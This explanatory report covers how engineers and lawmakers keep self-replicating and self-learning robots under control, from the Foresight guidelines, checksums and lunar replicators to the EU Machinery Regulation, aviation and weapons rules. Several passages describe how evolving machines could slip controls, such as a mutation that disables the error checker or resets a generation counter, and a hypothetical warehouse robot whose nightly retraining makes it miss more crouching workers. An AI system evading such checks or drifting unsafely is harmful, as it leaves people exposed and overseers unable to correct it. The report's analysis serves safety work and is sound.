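Some protection doesn't depend on approving the right updates. Nguyen and colleagues describe SafeFall, which detects when the robot can no longer prevent a fall and then takes over from the main controller. It spreads the impact and shields the robot's most fragile parts. Its developers tested it on a full-sized humanoid by pulling the robot over with ropes at 3 metres per second. SafeFall protects the robot, but protecting a person standing in the way would require other measures, such as giving the robot a lighter body, soft padding and weaker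 motors.

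## Should robots that reproduce be prevented from evolving?

A safety filter protects people only if every robot has one. A manufacturer can ensure this for the robots it builds. But if a robot builds other robots, a copying mistake could leave the filter out of one of them, and that robot's descendants would lack it too.

Engineers have proposed self-copying machines to build industry on the Moon and to manufacture products molecule by molecule. Some want to make such machines incapable of evolving, while others want robots to reproduce so that they can evolve.

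### What evolution needs

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book surveying machines that build copies of themselves, take three conditions for evolution from biology: multiplication (a machine produces more of its kind), heredity (copies resemble the machine that made them), and variability (copying is slightly inexact, and later copies inherit the differences). If some of those differences affect how many copies a machine makes or how long it lasts, natural selection follows. Nobody has to write a fitness function, because the number of surviving copies measures fitness.

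Suppose that 1,000 mining robots each build one copy a month, except for one whose altered design leaves out the sensor for detecting people. Because it doesn't have to fit that sensor to its copies, it builds two a month. The ordinary robots double in number each month while the altered ones triple, so after about 17 months half of the robots have no such sensor.

If the first robot had lost its sensor in a rockfall, its copies would still have had sensors, because the design they were built from was intact. If every copy were exact, selection could only change the proportions of existing designs, and with a single design it would have no effect. Removing heritable variation therefore stops evolution even if the robots keep reproducing.

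Preventing robots from evolving doesn't stop them from multiplying. A thousand robots that copy themselves exactly and double in number every month become about four million in a year, and they may use up the local supply of metal or power.

### From "discouraged" to "incapable"

The best-known rules against evolving machines come from the Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of programmable machines to build products with molecular precision. A workshop in Monterey, California, produced the first draft in February 1999. Its participants included Merkle and Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* had discussed safeguards for self-copying molecular machines in the 1980s. The participants modelled the draft on the voluntary rules that biologists had adopted for work on recombinant DNA.

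The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines* became stricter about evolution over time. Version 3.7, from June 2000, advised against it, and version 4, from October 2004, required that it be impossible. A draft of version 6 appeared in Jacobstein (2006), *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*.

| Version | Evolution and mutation | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 (2000) | Evolution in a self-replicating manufacturing system "is discouraged", and so is mutation "outside of sealed laboratory conditions" | Replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment |
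| 4 (2004) | Self-replicating machines, if there are any, "are incapable of evolutionary change" | Developers avoid it except in approved and controlled circumstances, and molecular manufacturing doesn't use it |
| Draft 6 (2006) | The introduction supports advice against designs that can survive mutation or evolve | The responsible path for manufacturing uses no autonomous replicators |

A company that let its replicators evolve in an open factory would have gone against advice in version 3.7 and failed a requirement in version 4. The failure would have counted only on a scorecard that the company filled in itself, with marks from 0 to 5.

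Version 3.7 also called for copied information to be "error free", which no physical process can guarantee. A more practical rule in the same version allowed for errors but made them fatal. The machine should encrypt its own description so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. Version 4 kept this idea as its example of how to prevent evolution. A designer would have to choose the encryption carefully, because with some common methods one wrong bit in the encrypted file produces only one wrong bit in the decoded file, which is the kind of small mutation the rule is meant to prevent.

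The later versions put more emphasis on avoiding replicators. In a 2004 paper, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a "nanofactory" the size of a desktop or larger could make products quickly without containing any part that can copy itself. According to the abstract in Foresight Institute's *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*, such systems need not move about, use natural resources or undergo gradual mutation. Jacobstein compared a machine removed from the factory to an unplugged light bulb, since both would be inert.

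The physicist Freeman Dyson thought the guidelines might be "a bit too cautious", but added that people could relax them later. The lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt pointed out that nearly half of them dealt with self-replication, which they also treated as unnecessary. She proposed an international body with exclusive rights to produce replicators. Lewis (2009) objected that the technology was still decades away and that nobody working on its foundations was waiting for rules to prevent replicators from escaping. Jacobstein himself warned that a 99.99 per cent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it.

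These objections concern timing and enforcement. None of them gives a reason to want a self-copying factory to evolve.

### Designs that break when altered

Freitas and Merkle go further than the guidelines and want the law to prohibit any artificial replicator that isn't "inherently safe". They define an inherently safe replicator as one that can't evolve or survive mutation, and that doesn't compete with living things for resources or use living things as raw material.

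One way to keep a self-reproducing robot from evolving is to give it a blueprint instead of a recipe. A blueprint lists the parts and where each one goes, while a recipe lists the steps for building it. If a recipe includes the step "add a leg segment" and an error repeats it, the result may be a robot with longer legs that still walks. If an error in a blueprint moves one bolt hole by two centimetres, the leg probably won't fit. The mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, preferred a recipe because he wanted to know how machines could become more complicated over generations. Freitas and Merkle conclude that a designer who wants to prevent evolution should use a blueprint instead.

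They also quote the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that ordinary engineering already tends to produce brittle designs like this. An engineer makes large jumps between designs and relies on precise patterns, so most small random changes ruin the result. Evolution can only reach a design through small changes, each of which left something that worked. Many small variations of an evolved design are therefore likely to work too, and a random copying error may produce one of them.

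One compromise is to evolve a controller and then freeze it. How the maker found the design does not affect whether a robot vacuum cleaner changes later. But a machine that copies itself may mutate easily because its design was evolved. A maker who used an evolutionary algorithm to design replicators would need to check how many small alterations of the result still worked.

Another approach is to keep the description outside the machine. Freitas and Merkle describe a broadcast architecture, in which a central computer sends each building instruction to many simple constructors, which carry it out without storing the plan. If one constructor receives an instruction incorrectly, it builds one faulty machine. That machine can't pass on a faulty plan, because it builds its own copies from the central computer's instructions. All building stops when the broadcast stops. Living cells use a similar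 arrangement, in which the nucleus sends out molecular messages and up to ten million ribosomes build proteins from them.

Designers can combine this with what Freitas and Merkle call a vitamin architecture, in which the machine needs a substance that people supply and that it can't find in its surroundings. They also advise against machines that mix their designs with those of other machines, as animals do through sex, because mixing creates new variants.

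If constructors take their instructions from a central broadcast, a mistake in it reaches all of them at once, much as a design flaw affects every robot in an identical fleet. Anyone who took over the transmitter would control them all. This arrangement suits a factory better than a distant planet, where a radio link may fail for days.

### How many altered copies get through?

A machine that carries its own description can check it before building anything. The usual tool is a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole description and stored with it. The machine repeats the calculation on the new copy and stops if the two numbers differ.

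Take a description of 10⁹ bits, about 125 megabytes, and assume that each bit has a chance of 10⁻¹² of changing when the machine copies it. The expected number of errors per copy is:

10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.001

About one copy in 1,000 therefore contains an alteration. A population that has made two million copies would have produced about 2,000 altered ones, and natural selection would favor any that multiplied faster.

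Adding a 64-bit checksum would practically eliminate random errors in the description as a source of evolution. The checksum has 2⁶⁴ possible values, so a random alteration has a chance of about 1/2⁶⁴, or 5 × 10⁻²⁰, of giving the same value as the original. Among 2,000 altered copies, the chance that even one passes is about 10⁻¹⁶.

The rate calculated for a 64-bit checksum applies only if the check runs. Suppose that in one machine in a million the checking circuit is broken and lets everything through. Altered descriptions then reach the building stage about once in a billion copies, which is far above the calculated rate. Most of these alterations would still die out, because the altered offspring would have a working checker that stopped them from reproducing. But an alteration that removed the checker would survive, and nothing would stop further changes in that machine's descendants.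 Designers should therefore worry more about the checker than about the length of the checksum.

Some changes never appear in the description. Phoenix pointed out that a construction error in a robot arm might make the arms it builds more likely to have the same error. Yudkowsky compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold without any change to DNA. Suppose a slightly bent arm drills every hole half a millimetre too far left, and arms assembled with such holes are bent the same way. The bend is then inherited even though every copy of the description is perfect. A checksum can't detect it, and broadcasting the instructions doesn't prevent it. The makers would need to measure new arms against a gauge the machines hadn't built.

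Robots could also evolve by loading their learned weights or stored notes into their offspring, which would inherit whatever the parents had learned, good or bad. Freitas and Merkle argue that replicators become less safe as they become able to pass on more versatile memories. A checksum on those memories would show only that the offspring received an exact copy.

The check also doesn't stop deliberate changes, because a person who edits the description can calculate a new checksum. Preventing that requires a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the key has to stay out of the machines. No check can fix a design that was dangerous from the start.

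### Self-replicating machines for the Moon

A Canadian project set out to build a machine that could copy itself from lunar materials. By 2019 it had nearly finished a 3D-printed electric motor and was still working on printed vacuum tubes, which would serve as electronics because they need only a few materials that the Moon can supply. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben consider how to keep such machines under control. Self-replication is attractive because it is fast. They calculate that if each machine makes two copies per generation, one machine becomes about two million in 13 generations.

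They compare four arrangements, according to who builds the machines and whether the copies vary.

| | Identical copies | Copies with variation |
|---|---|---|
| A central facility builds them | An ordinary factory with strict quality control | EvoSphere, a supervised site for evolving robots |
| The machines build each other | Replicators that can't evolve | Replicators that evolve |

The ordinary factory is the easiest to control, but its output can't grow exponentially. Eiben's earlier proposal, EvoSphere, would let robot designs evolve while people controlled construction. It has a birth clinic that builds the robots, a nursery where each one learns to use its body, and an arena where only robots that do their job well may reproduce. Operators could stop construction at any time, although robots already built would keep running. Ellery and Eiben reject evolving replicators as too dangerous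 because they would combine fast growth with unwanted changes in form and behaviour. They prefer replicators that can't evolve, because these can still multiply exponentially.

To hold the machines to that, the proposal includes several layers of defence, modelled on how a navy protects its ships. Two of these layers rely on supplies that people can cut off. The machines would need salt from Earth to make magnets and silicone plastics and to process metal, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. They would also need tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium to make motors, tool steel and the cathodes of their vacuum tubes. These would come from asteroid material at a central mine near the lunar south pole.

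Cutting off supplies stops new machines from being built but leaves existing ones running. The machines could presumably salvage tungsten from wrecks, but that would at most replace lost machines. Ellery and Eiben note that the salt method wouldn't work on Mars, and that central supply points become bottlenecks as the population grows.

Another layer is a frozen controller. The machines would use small analogue neural networks whose weights engineers set beforehand, and they could receive messages but not send them to each other. No two printed circuits come out exactly alike, so each network needs some adjustment after printing, but a circuit that can adjust its weights can also learn. Ellery and Eiben don't resolve this difficulty. An engineer might allow the adjustment once, against a fixed test, and then disconnect the mechanism that makes it.

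The remaining layer protects the description with error-correcting codes, which detect and repair mistakes. The Hamming code, one of the simplest, adds three check bits to every four bits of data, so that any single error among the seven can be located and reversed. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing, an unprotected group of four goes wrong about 4 times in a million. A protected group fails only if at least two of its seven bits change, which happens about 2 times in 100 billion. This protection takes 75 per cent more memory. Designers can also nest one code inside another, which lowers the error rate exponentially as the resources needed grow linearly.

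Ellery and Eiben would also give the machines a generation counter, like the limit on how often most human cells can divide. When the counter ran out, that line would stop reproducing. Any mutation that reset the counter would give any machine that carried it a huge advantage, so they suggest storing such critical information in several copies and taking a majority vote.

They are less confident than this list of defences suggests, because they think that some evolutionary divergence in a growing population is inevitable. Error correction may therefore slow evolution without stopping it. They also consider letting the machines learn and evolve in directions that people choose, for example by using a more detailed fitness function, but doubt that this would work. They write that "partial control is no control" and that it may be worse than none because it gives an illusion of safety.

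That claim is too strong for robots in general. A speed filter controls only part of what a learning robot does, yet it still prevents collisions when its sensors and model are right. The claim is more plausible for replicators, because a single machine that escapes the limits can have a million descendants. But it also counts against Ellery and Eiben's own plan, in which error correction is only partial. Their plan is defensible because the supply cut-offs don't depend on the machines' design staying the same. A mutated machine still needs tungsten, unless it finds a way to build motors and tools from something else.

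### Evolution with a central birthplace

Eiben later considered the opposite case, in which people want robots to evolve. Eiben and colleagues use the term "second-order engineering" for building a system that then builds the robots. They see uses for this in mines, nuclear plants and other places where people can't easily go to redesign a machine. They argue that the danger doesn't depend on the robots becoming very intelligent, just as a swarm of locusts can strip the crops from a whole region without being clever.

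They distinguish three risks:

- **Multiplication.** The robots reproduce so fast that they exhaust space, energy or raw materials.
- **Maladaptation.** Selection for a task produces behaviour that helps with the task and harms people.
- **Domination.** The robots become better than people at understanding and planning, and end up arranging human lives, perhaps kindly, in the way that parents arrange a child's.

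The first risk doesn't require copying errors, and the third is the most speculative. The evidence is strongest for maladaptation, because evolutionary searches in simulation already produce it regularly.

The main proposed control is to let robots reproduce only at one centre, or a few. The centre would count and limit the robots it built, test each new one before release, and have a switch that stopped all reproduction. Because a robot's design exists as a file before anyone builds it, the centre could also examine the file and delete it if it failed a safety test.

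Limiting how fast robots can be built prevents exponential growth. If a population starts with one robot and doubles every month, it reaches about 4,000 in a year and 17 million in two. A centre that builds ten robots a day makes 3,650 in the first year and 7,300 in two, however often the robots try to reproduce. In 2019 Ellery and Eiben called full centralisation impractical, but they wanted exponential growth for a lunar industry. Someone who wants better mining robots rather than millions of them loses little by accepting the limit.

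Their second control is prediction. Engineers would record what the robots do and simulate how the population might evolve, so that people could intervene early. Eiben and colleagues concede that nobody can yet model robot evolution in the real world, but note that weather forecasts are useful without being exact. The third control is to build values into the robots, such as having no wish to reproduce outside the centre. They warn that selection may gradually weaken any of these controls, so people would have to keep checking and adjusting them.

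Of the three, the centre deserves the most trust, because it works even when nobody has predicted how the robots will behave. It relies on parts and machinery that the robots don't have, whereas built-in values are part of the design that evolution changes. It also helps establish who is responsible, since somebody approves each robot before it leaves. Eiben and colleagues add that if people come to regard a population of evolving robots as a form of life, some may object to using the stop switch at all.

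A population that keeps changing needs new tests in every generation. The centre could reduce that burden by releasing only a few fixed designs and keeping evolution indoors. But robots in a distant mine could then no longer adapt on site, and that adaptation is the main reason for evolving them there.

### Iida's reply, and what physical evolution has achieved

The engineer Fumiya Iida thinks such fears are exaggerated. At the University of Cambridge, he and his colleagues built a "mother" robot that assembled small crawling robots from one to five plastic cubes, each with a motor inside. It tested how well each one moved and based the next generation on the best designs. Iida reports in *How we built a robot that can evolve* that the best robots of the last generation completed the movement task twice as fast as the best of the first.

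Iida acknowledges that the crawlers surprised their makers with shapes and movements that an engineer would probably not have tried. But he says that evolving robots "will always be" within the boundaries engineers expect and under their control, because engineers build technology piece by piece from an understanding of how things work. He also worries that undue fear could stifle research.

Iida is right about his own robots. The crawlers couldn't build anything, the supply of cubes was limited, and the experimenters could switch off the machine that assembled the crawlers. The experimenters in effect already had the central birthplace that Eiben and colleagues recommend. This supports limiting reproduction as a means of control, but it doesn't show that engineers understand what evolution produces. It also doesn't justify the word "always", since Iida sees no reason why later robots couldn't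 become mothers themselves.

The landmarks that Eiben and colleagues list show how far earlier projects were from that point.

| Year | Project | What it did | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | GOLEM | Evolved bodies and controllers together in simulation, then built the results | Evolution in the physical world |
| 2005 | Molecubes | A robot made of cubes built a replica of itself | Inherited variation |
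| 2012 | Tadro | Tested successive generations of swimming robots in hardware | More than one robot at a time |
| 2015 | Cambridge "mother" robot | Built and tested successive generations with little human help | Offspring that could reproduce |
| 2016 | Robot Baby Project | Combined the designs of two physical robots and built their offspring, which joined them | Sensors |
| 2019 | Autonomous Robot Evolution | Built robots with sensors from an encoded design, without human hands | Manufacture of its own motors, batteries and computers |

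In 2021, Eiben and colleagues expected the first robots able to reproduce and evolve more or less by themselves to arrive within a decade. Later that year, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported clusters of frog cells that swept loose cells into piles, some of which developed into new clusters that did the same. An evolutionary algorithm found a parent shape that kept the process going for more generations. The offspring didn't inherit that shape, so the clusters multiplied without evolving.

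In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University demonstrated bar-shaped modules that connected with magnets to form larger robots. These robots could grow by adding more ready-made modules, and one used an extra bar like a walking stick to move downhill faster. But they did not produce offspring that inherited their design with variations. In 2026 no one had yet built the complete self-evolving robot that Feng, Wang and Zhu describe.

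All these robots depend on people for their parts or materials. As long as they do, whoever supplies the motors, batteries and computer chips can stop them from reproducing by withholding those parts, even without a built-in stop switch. The lunar project aims to remove most of that dependence, so its designers want to keep salt and tungsten under human control.

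## What do laws and standards require of robots that change after release?

Withholding parts can stop robots from reproducing, but it doesn't stop an ordinary robot from rewriting its controller after sale. Lawmakers and standards committees have begun to write rules for such changes. Few of the rules forbid them, and most allow them within limits that the maker set and assessed before sale. Some require a new approval for changes beyond those limits.

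### The EU Machinery Regulation

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. In the recitals, the European Union notes that machines can now learn new actions and become more autonomous, and cites a European Commission report that found gaps in the old directive.

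The regulation covers factory arms and warehouse robots but not cars, aircraft or weapons. It also excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, which would normally include robot vacuum cleaners. If those rules don't cover a risk, makers must follow the General Product Safety Regulation of 2023, which lists a product's ability to evolve and learn among the factors to consider in judging its safety. Neither regulation makes clear whether a humanoid that does housework is a household appliance.

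Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. According to a summary by the European Parliament, six categories must instead be assessed by a "notified body", a testing organisation that a national government has designated for the work. Two of those categories concern learning. One covers safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and rely on machine learning to carry out a safety function. The other covers machines with such a system built in, though the notified body examines only that system, not the whole machine.

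A safety function carries out a protective measure, such as stopping a robot when somebody steps in front of it, and could increase a risk if it fails. A robot that learns faster routes through a warehouse doesn't fall into either category if a separate, fixed system keeps it from hitting people. The regulation therefore gives makers a commercial reason to keep learning out of the part that protects people, as the Simplex architecture does.

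All makers of machinery must meet a list of safety requirements, and several of these bear directly on robots that change.

| Subject | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Include hazards, foreseeable at the time of sale, that may arise from the machine's intended evolution |
| Limits of safety functions | Set them in the risk assessment, and prevent any later change by the machine or its operators that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning |
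| Range of action | Keep a self-evolving machine within its defined task and movement space |
| Correction | Make it possible at all times to correct a self-evolving machine so that it stays safe |
| Software records | Have the machine identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to it; keep a log of uploaded versions of safety software for five years |
| Decision records | For self-evolving machines, record data on the safety decisions that software makes, and keep the data for one year |
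| Communication | Where relevant, have a self-evolving machine tell operators what it is going to do and why |

Machinery law now requires robots to behave as designed. Makers must define a robot's task and the space it works in beforehand, and keep it within those limits. The robot may alter its own settings unless the change could lead to a hazardous situation.

How many learning systems qualify depends on how the word "could" is interpreted. If a maker must show that no possible change to a neural network could ever cause harm, very few will, because nobody can yet verify large networks. Many would qualify if showing that the changes stay within tested limits were enough. Under the regulation, a machine must also come as close as possible to meeting the objectives where the state of the art does not allow its maker to meet them all. A maker could cite that clause in defence of a learning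 system, but a regulator could reply that freezing the system is a safe alternative within the state of the art.

The duty to assess future evolution also has a gap, because it covers only what the maker intends and can foresee. Shao and colleagues measured drift in software agents that nobody intended and few people had foreseen before their study. A maker who overlooked similar drift in a robot might satisfy this duty and still break the rules on control systems, which apply whether or not anyone foresaw the problem.

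### When a change counts as a new machine

Some changes are large enough for the law to treat whoever makes them as the manufacturer. That person then has to assess the machine again and take responsibility for it. The European Union calls such a change a "substantial modification" and sets three conditions:

- the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change;
- it affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk;
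- it calls either for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The definition includes software changes. A factory that fits a heavier gripper and new control code to a robot arm may well meet all three conditions. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use are exempt from the manufacturer's duties.

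These conditions fit changes made by people better than changes a robot learns. If the manufacturer planned for the robot to learn, the first condition fails, so the learning doesn't trigger a new assessment however far it goes. If the robot's behaviour changes in a way that nobody planned, the first two conditions may hold, but the duty falls on the "natural or legal person" who carried out the modification, and a robot is neither. The third condition can also fail, because the obvious remedy for a robot that has learned to brake too late is to restore its earlier software, which doesn't require a new guard.

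The rule on substantial modification provides little protection when a robot changes itself, so the protection has to come from the first assessment and from the limits on what the control system may do.

### Does a frozen model count as "self-evolving"?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A neural network that goes on learning after sale clearly qualifies, but most networks in machines today learn only before sale. Intertek (2025) reads the term as covering these as well. Intertek is a company that tests and certifies products, and it sells the kind of assessment that this reading would make compulsory.

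The wording favours a narrower reading. A frozen network doesn't evolve in any ordinary sense once it is in the machine. The duty to assess "intended evolution" concerns hazards during a machine's life, which makes sense only if the machine can change after sale. The regulation's list of safety components also has separate entries for software that ensures safety functions and for self-evolving components, and a frozen network fits under the first. The drafting history also supports this reading. In 2021 the Commission proposed compulsory outside assessment for all AI systems that ensure safety functions, but the final text replaced that phrase with the one about self-evolving behaviour.

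The narrow reading seems the better one, because legislators who wanted to cover all machine learning could have written just "machine learning". The case for the broad reading rests more on the law's purpose than on its wording. One reason to put a product on the compulsory list is that its risks are hard to assess, and this applies to frozen networks too, since they are as opaque as networks that keep learning. The words "fully or partially" also suggest that the legislators wanted to cover more than the pure case.

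For now, the two readings differ less in practice than they appear to. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and makers of products on that list may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that the Commission has formally recognised, and products that follow them are legally presumed safe. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), officials confirmed that when standards are missing or late, a notified body must do the assessment. Without a standard for AI, a company that sells a frozen neural detector as a separate component will therefore need a notified body under either reading.

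The dispute matters more for robot makers that build their own detectors. The compulsory list has an entry for machines with a built-in self-evolving safety system, but the second list has no equivalent entry for built-in detectors. Under the narrow reading, a company that trains a network, freezes it and installs it in its own robot can apparently assess the whole robot itself, whereas the broad reading rules this out.

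The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation that might address the question. Members agreed at the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) that the guide should focus mainly on AI and cybersecurity. But officials told the expert group that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

By November 2026, the Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation still lacked its part on AI. *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account by IBF Solutions, which sells safety-compliance software, reports that the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November. The one on control systems covers only the points about outside interference and version logs, not the one about changes a machine makes while learning. The drafting group had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions, and the explanations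 for autonomous mobile machines were also unfinished. The Commission still aimed to publish the whole guide by the end of the year.

### The AI Act, and how the 2026 Omnibus changed it

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with continued learning more directly. Its two relevant provisions apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in products that need outside assessment.

Article 15 requires developers of systems that go on learning to remove the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and to take measures against any that remain. In a feedback loop, a system's own outputs become the data it learns from. For example, if a robot fails to notice a crouching worker, records the scene as empty floor, and then trains on that record, it learns to treat crouching workers as empty floor.

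Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes don't count as substantial if the developer set them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For example, if the developer documented that a system will adjust its detection threshold between 0.4 and 0.5, later movement within that range needs no new assessment. The article thus treats such a system much like an adaptive controller.

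Machinery was originally due to come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's annex for products that have their own safety law. As a result, most of the Act, including Articles 15 and 43, no longer applies to machines directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

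The Omnibus lists the articles that the Commission has to carry over. The list includes Article 15, so the rule on feedback loops should eventually apply to robots, along with duties to monitor products after sale and to report serious incidents. Article 43 isn't on the list, so makers of learning robots will rely on the Machinery Regulation's exception for changes "foreseen or planned" by the manufacturer. This exception is looser than Article 43 because it doesn't require the maker to fix each change in advance or to describe it in the documentation that the assessor sees.

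From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, possibly as late as August 2028, robots will be subject only to the Machinery Regulation in its current form. It has no specific rule on feedback loops, although a loop that stopped a robot from detecting people would already break its rules on control systems.

### A warehouse robot that retunes itself at night

Suppose a company sells a robot that carries crates through a warehouse where people also work. A neural network gives each camera image a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a person, and the robot stops at 0.4 or above. At first it also stops about 40 times a shift for coats and cardboard boxes. Each night it retrains the network on the day's images to reduce these false stops. After a month there are only 10 a shift, but the share of crouching people it misses has risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200. (The figures are made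 up.)

The robot is machinery, and detecting people is a safety function. The network learns after sale, so it counts as self-evolving under either interpretation of the term. A notified body must therefore examine the detection system before the maker can sell the robot, but it does not examine other parts, such as the lifting gear.

Before the sale, the maker must also assess what the nightly training might do. It can't examine every network the robot might produce, so it has to set limits and assess those. It could store images of 3,000 encounters with people, including some who are crouching, partly hidden or in dark clothing, and have the robot reject any new network that misses a person in any of them. By the rule of three, a network that passes probably misses no more than 1 in 1,000 people in similar situations. The maker would need to replace the images regularly so that the networks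 don't become suited to one test.

Without such a check, the robot would break the law by the end of the month. The regulation forbids changes that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning. Missing five times as many crouching people is plainly such a change, even though average performance, counting false stops, has improved.

The robot must also keep records. If it produces a new version each night, the five-year log will eventually hold about 1,800 versions. The text refers to versions "uploaded" after sale, and a lawyer might argue that a robot that trains its own network uploads nothing. The maker would be unwise to rely on this argument, because the separate duty to collect evidence of changes to installed software doesn't use that word. The maker must also keep a year's data on the detector's decisions and be able to correct the robot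 at any time, for instance by restoring the network that the notified body examined.

Nightly training doesn't count as a substantial modification, because the maker planned it. But under the EU's standard type-examination procedure, the maker must tell the notified body about changes to the approved design that may affect its compliance, and those changes need further approval. No notified body will examine a new network every morning, so the maker's best course is probably to ask it to approve the training procedure, the limits and the nightly check together, as parts of the design. We don't know whether notified bodies will agree to that. In April 2025 they had only just set up a working group on AI safety features.

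Three other ways of reducing the false stops would have different legal effects.

| What happens at night | Self-evolving? | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The robot retrains its network and installs the result | Yes | A notified body must assess the detection system, including the limits on training |
| The robot moves the threshold between 0.4 and 0.5 by a fixed rule | Unclear, since the rule involves no machine learning but the network does | The maker tests both ends of the range before sale |
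| The robot sends its images to the maker, whose engineers retrain, test and release a new version | No, on the narrow reading | The maker covers planned updates in its first risk assessment and logs each version |
| The warehouse owner adds another company's learning software | Yes | The owner may become the manufacturer, if the change also requires new protective devices |

The third option, a versioned release as in software engineering, avoids most of the legal uncertainty. A maker that chose it would lose little, since robots stop unnecessarily for coats in many warehouses.

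If the retrained robot injures somebody, a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, determines who pays. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026. When courts judge whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers also can't escape liability by proving that the defect arose later if it was caused by software still under their control. These rules close much of the gap that Matthias described, at least for compensation, because nobody has to show that a particular engineer was to blame.

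### Standards for factory, care and humanoid robots

Laws such as the Machinery Regulation set aims, and standards give engineers the details of how to meet them. For robots that learn, most of those details don't exist yet. The European Commission asked for standards on AI safety features in January 2025. Three months later, a representative of the European standards bodies told the expert group that he knew of no machinery committee working on the subject, and suggested that few machines used AI for safety. In April 2026, according to the Commission, reviewers had nearly finished checking about 670 existing machinery standards against the regulation. If a standard doesn't cover the new AI requirements, the Commission will recognise it only with a restriction noting the gap.

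IBF Solutions describes two technical reports that engineers can use in the meantime, although such reports impose no requirements. ISO/TR 22100-5, from 2021, covers how machine learning affects the general method of assessing a machine's risks, and its contents have gone into a draft revision of the main standard, EN ISO 12100. The draft deals with unintended "self-developing" behaviour, a useful addition because the law mentions only intended evolution. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, describes methods for using AI within safety functions.

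The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, follows the older approach, in which authorised people configure the safety settings and then protect them against unauthorised change. A factory arm may learn a better way to pick up a part, but its speed and force limits have to stay where the engineer set them.

ISO 13482, the 2014 standard for personal care robots, covers the risk that a robot may make a wrong decision by itself. It requires designers to keep that risk acceptable, either by making the decision more reliable or by limiting the harm it can do. The same approach can apply to decisions the robot has learned to make. But the standard assumes that the designer assesses the robot before release, and it offers little guidance on robots that make decisions differently a year later.

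Humanoids still lack a safety standard of their own. Existing standards usually treat cutting the power as a safe response to a fault, but a humanoid without power falls over. The ISO 25785-1 project is meant to fill that gap for industrial robots that have to balance actively. It addresses stability, not learning, so even the finished standard would leave self-modification to more general rules.

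### Aircraft

Aviation comes closest to making the fixed-design principle a rule. An aircraft maker obtains approval for a particular design, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) require further approval for changes to it, with closer scrutiny for major ones. Flight software that rewrote itself during a flight would no longer match the design the agencies had approved.

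EASA's concept papers on machine learning, which began to appear in 2021, cover models that learn before approval and are frozen when EASA approves them. They leave learning during operation for later. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, and treats the second as a separate and harder assurance problem. Applicants have no established way to get a system that learns in flight approved, though neither agency has declared a permanent ban.

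Adaptive controllers are different, because engineers can analyse their rules before approval, and the X-15 accident shows why they need to.

The Omnibus requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include one on feedback loops in systems that go on learning. The aviation rules could therefore soon regulate continued learning, which EASA doesn't yet have a procedure to approve.

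### Weapons

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons and machines specially designed for military or police use, so its limits on learning don't apply to them. In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to attack people. They would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and scale of use.

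The first of these bans concerns predictability, so it could cover a network that no longer learns if nobody could explain what the weapon would do in a crowded street. A weapon that kept learning in the field would be even harder to defend, because its users would have to predict the effects of a controller that didn't exist when they tested it. The Red Cross goes further here than the Machinery Regulation, which requires some machines to show operators what they will do and why, but doesn't ban a machine because people can't fully explain its effects.

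US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, allows changes to autonomous weapons but requires new tests afterward to make sure their safety features haven't deteriorated. Under the 2012 version, testers were to identify any new operating states and any changes in how the system moves between states. Gordon's agents run much the same check on themselves, though their plans are far smaller than a modern weapon's software.

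International talks on autonomous weapons have moved slowly. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The main negotiations take place in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional weapons. A group of government experts there had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. The group's drafts have included a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or control as the laws of war require. But the group works by consensus, so a single government can block the text. Its mandate also leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding.
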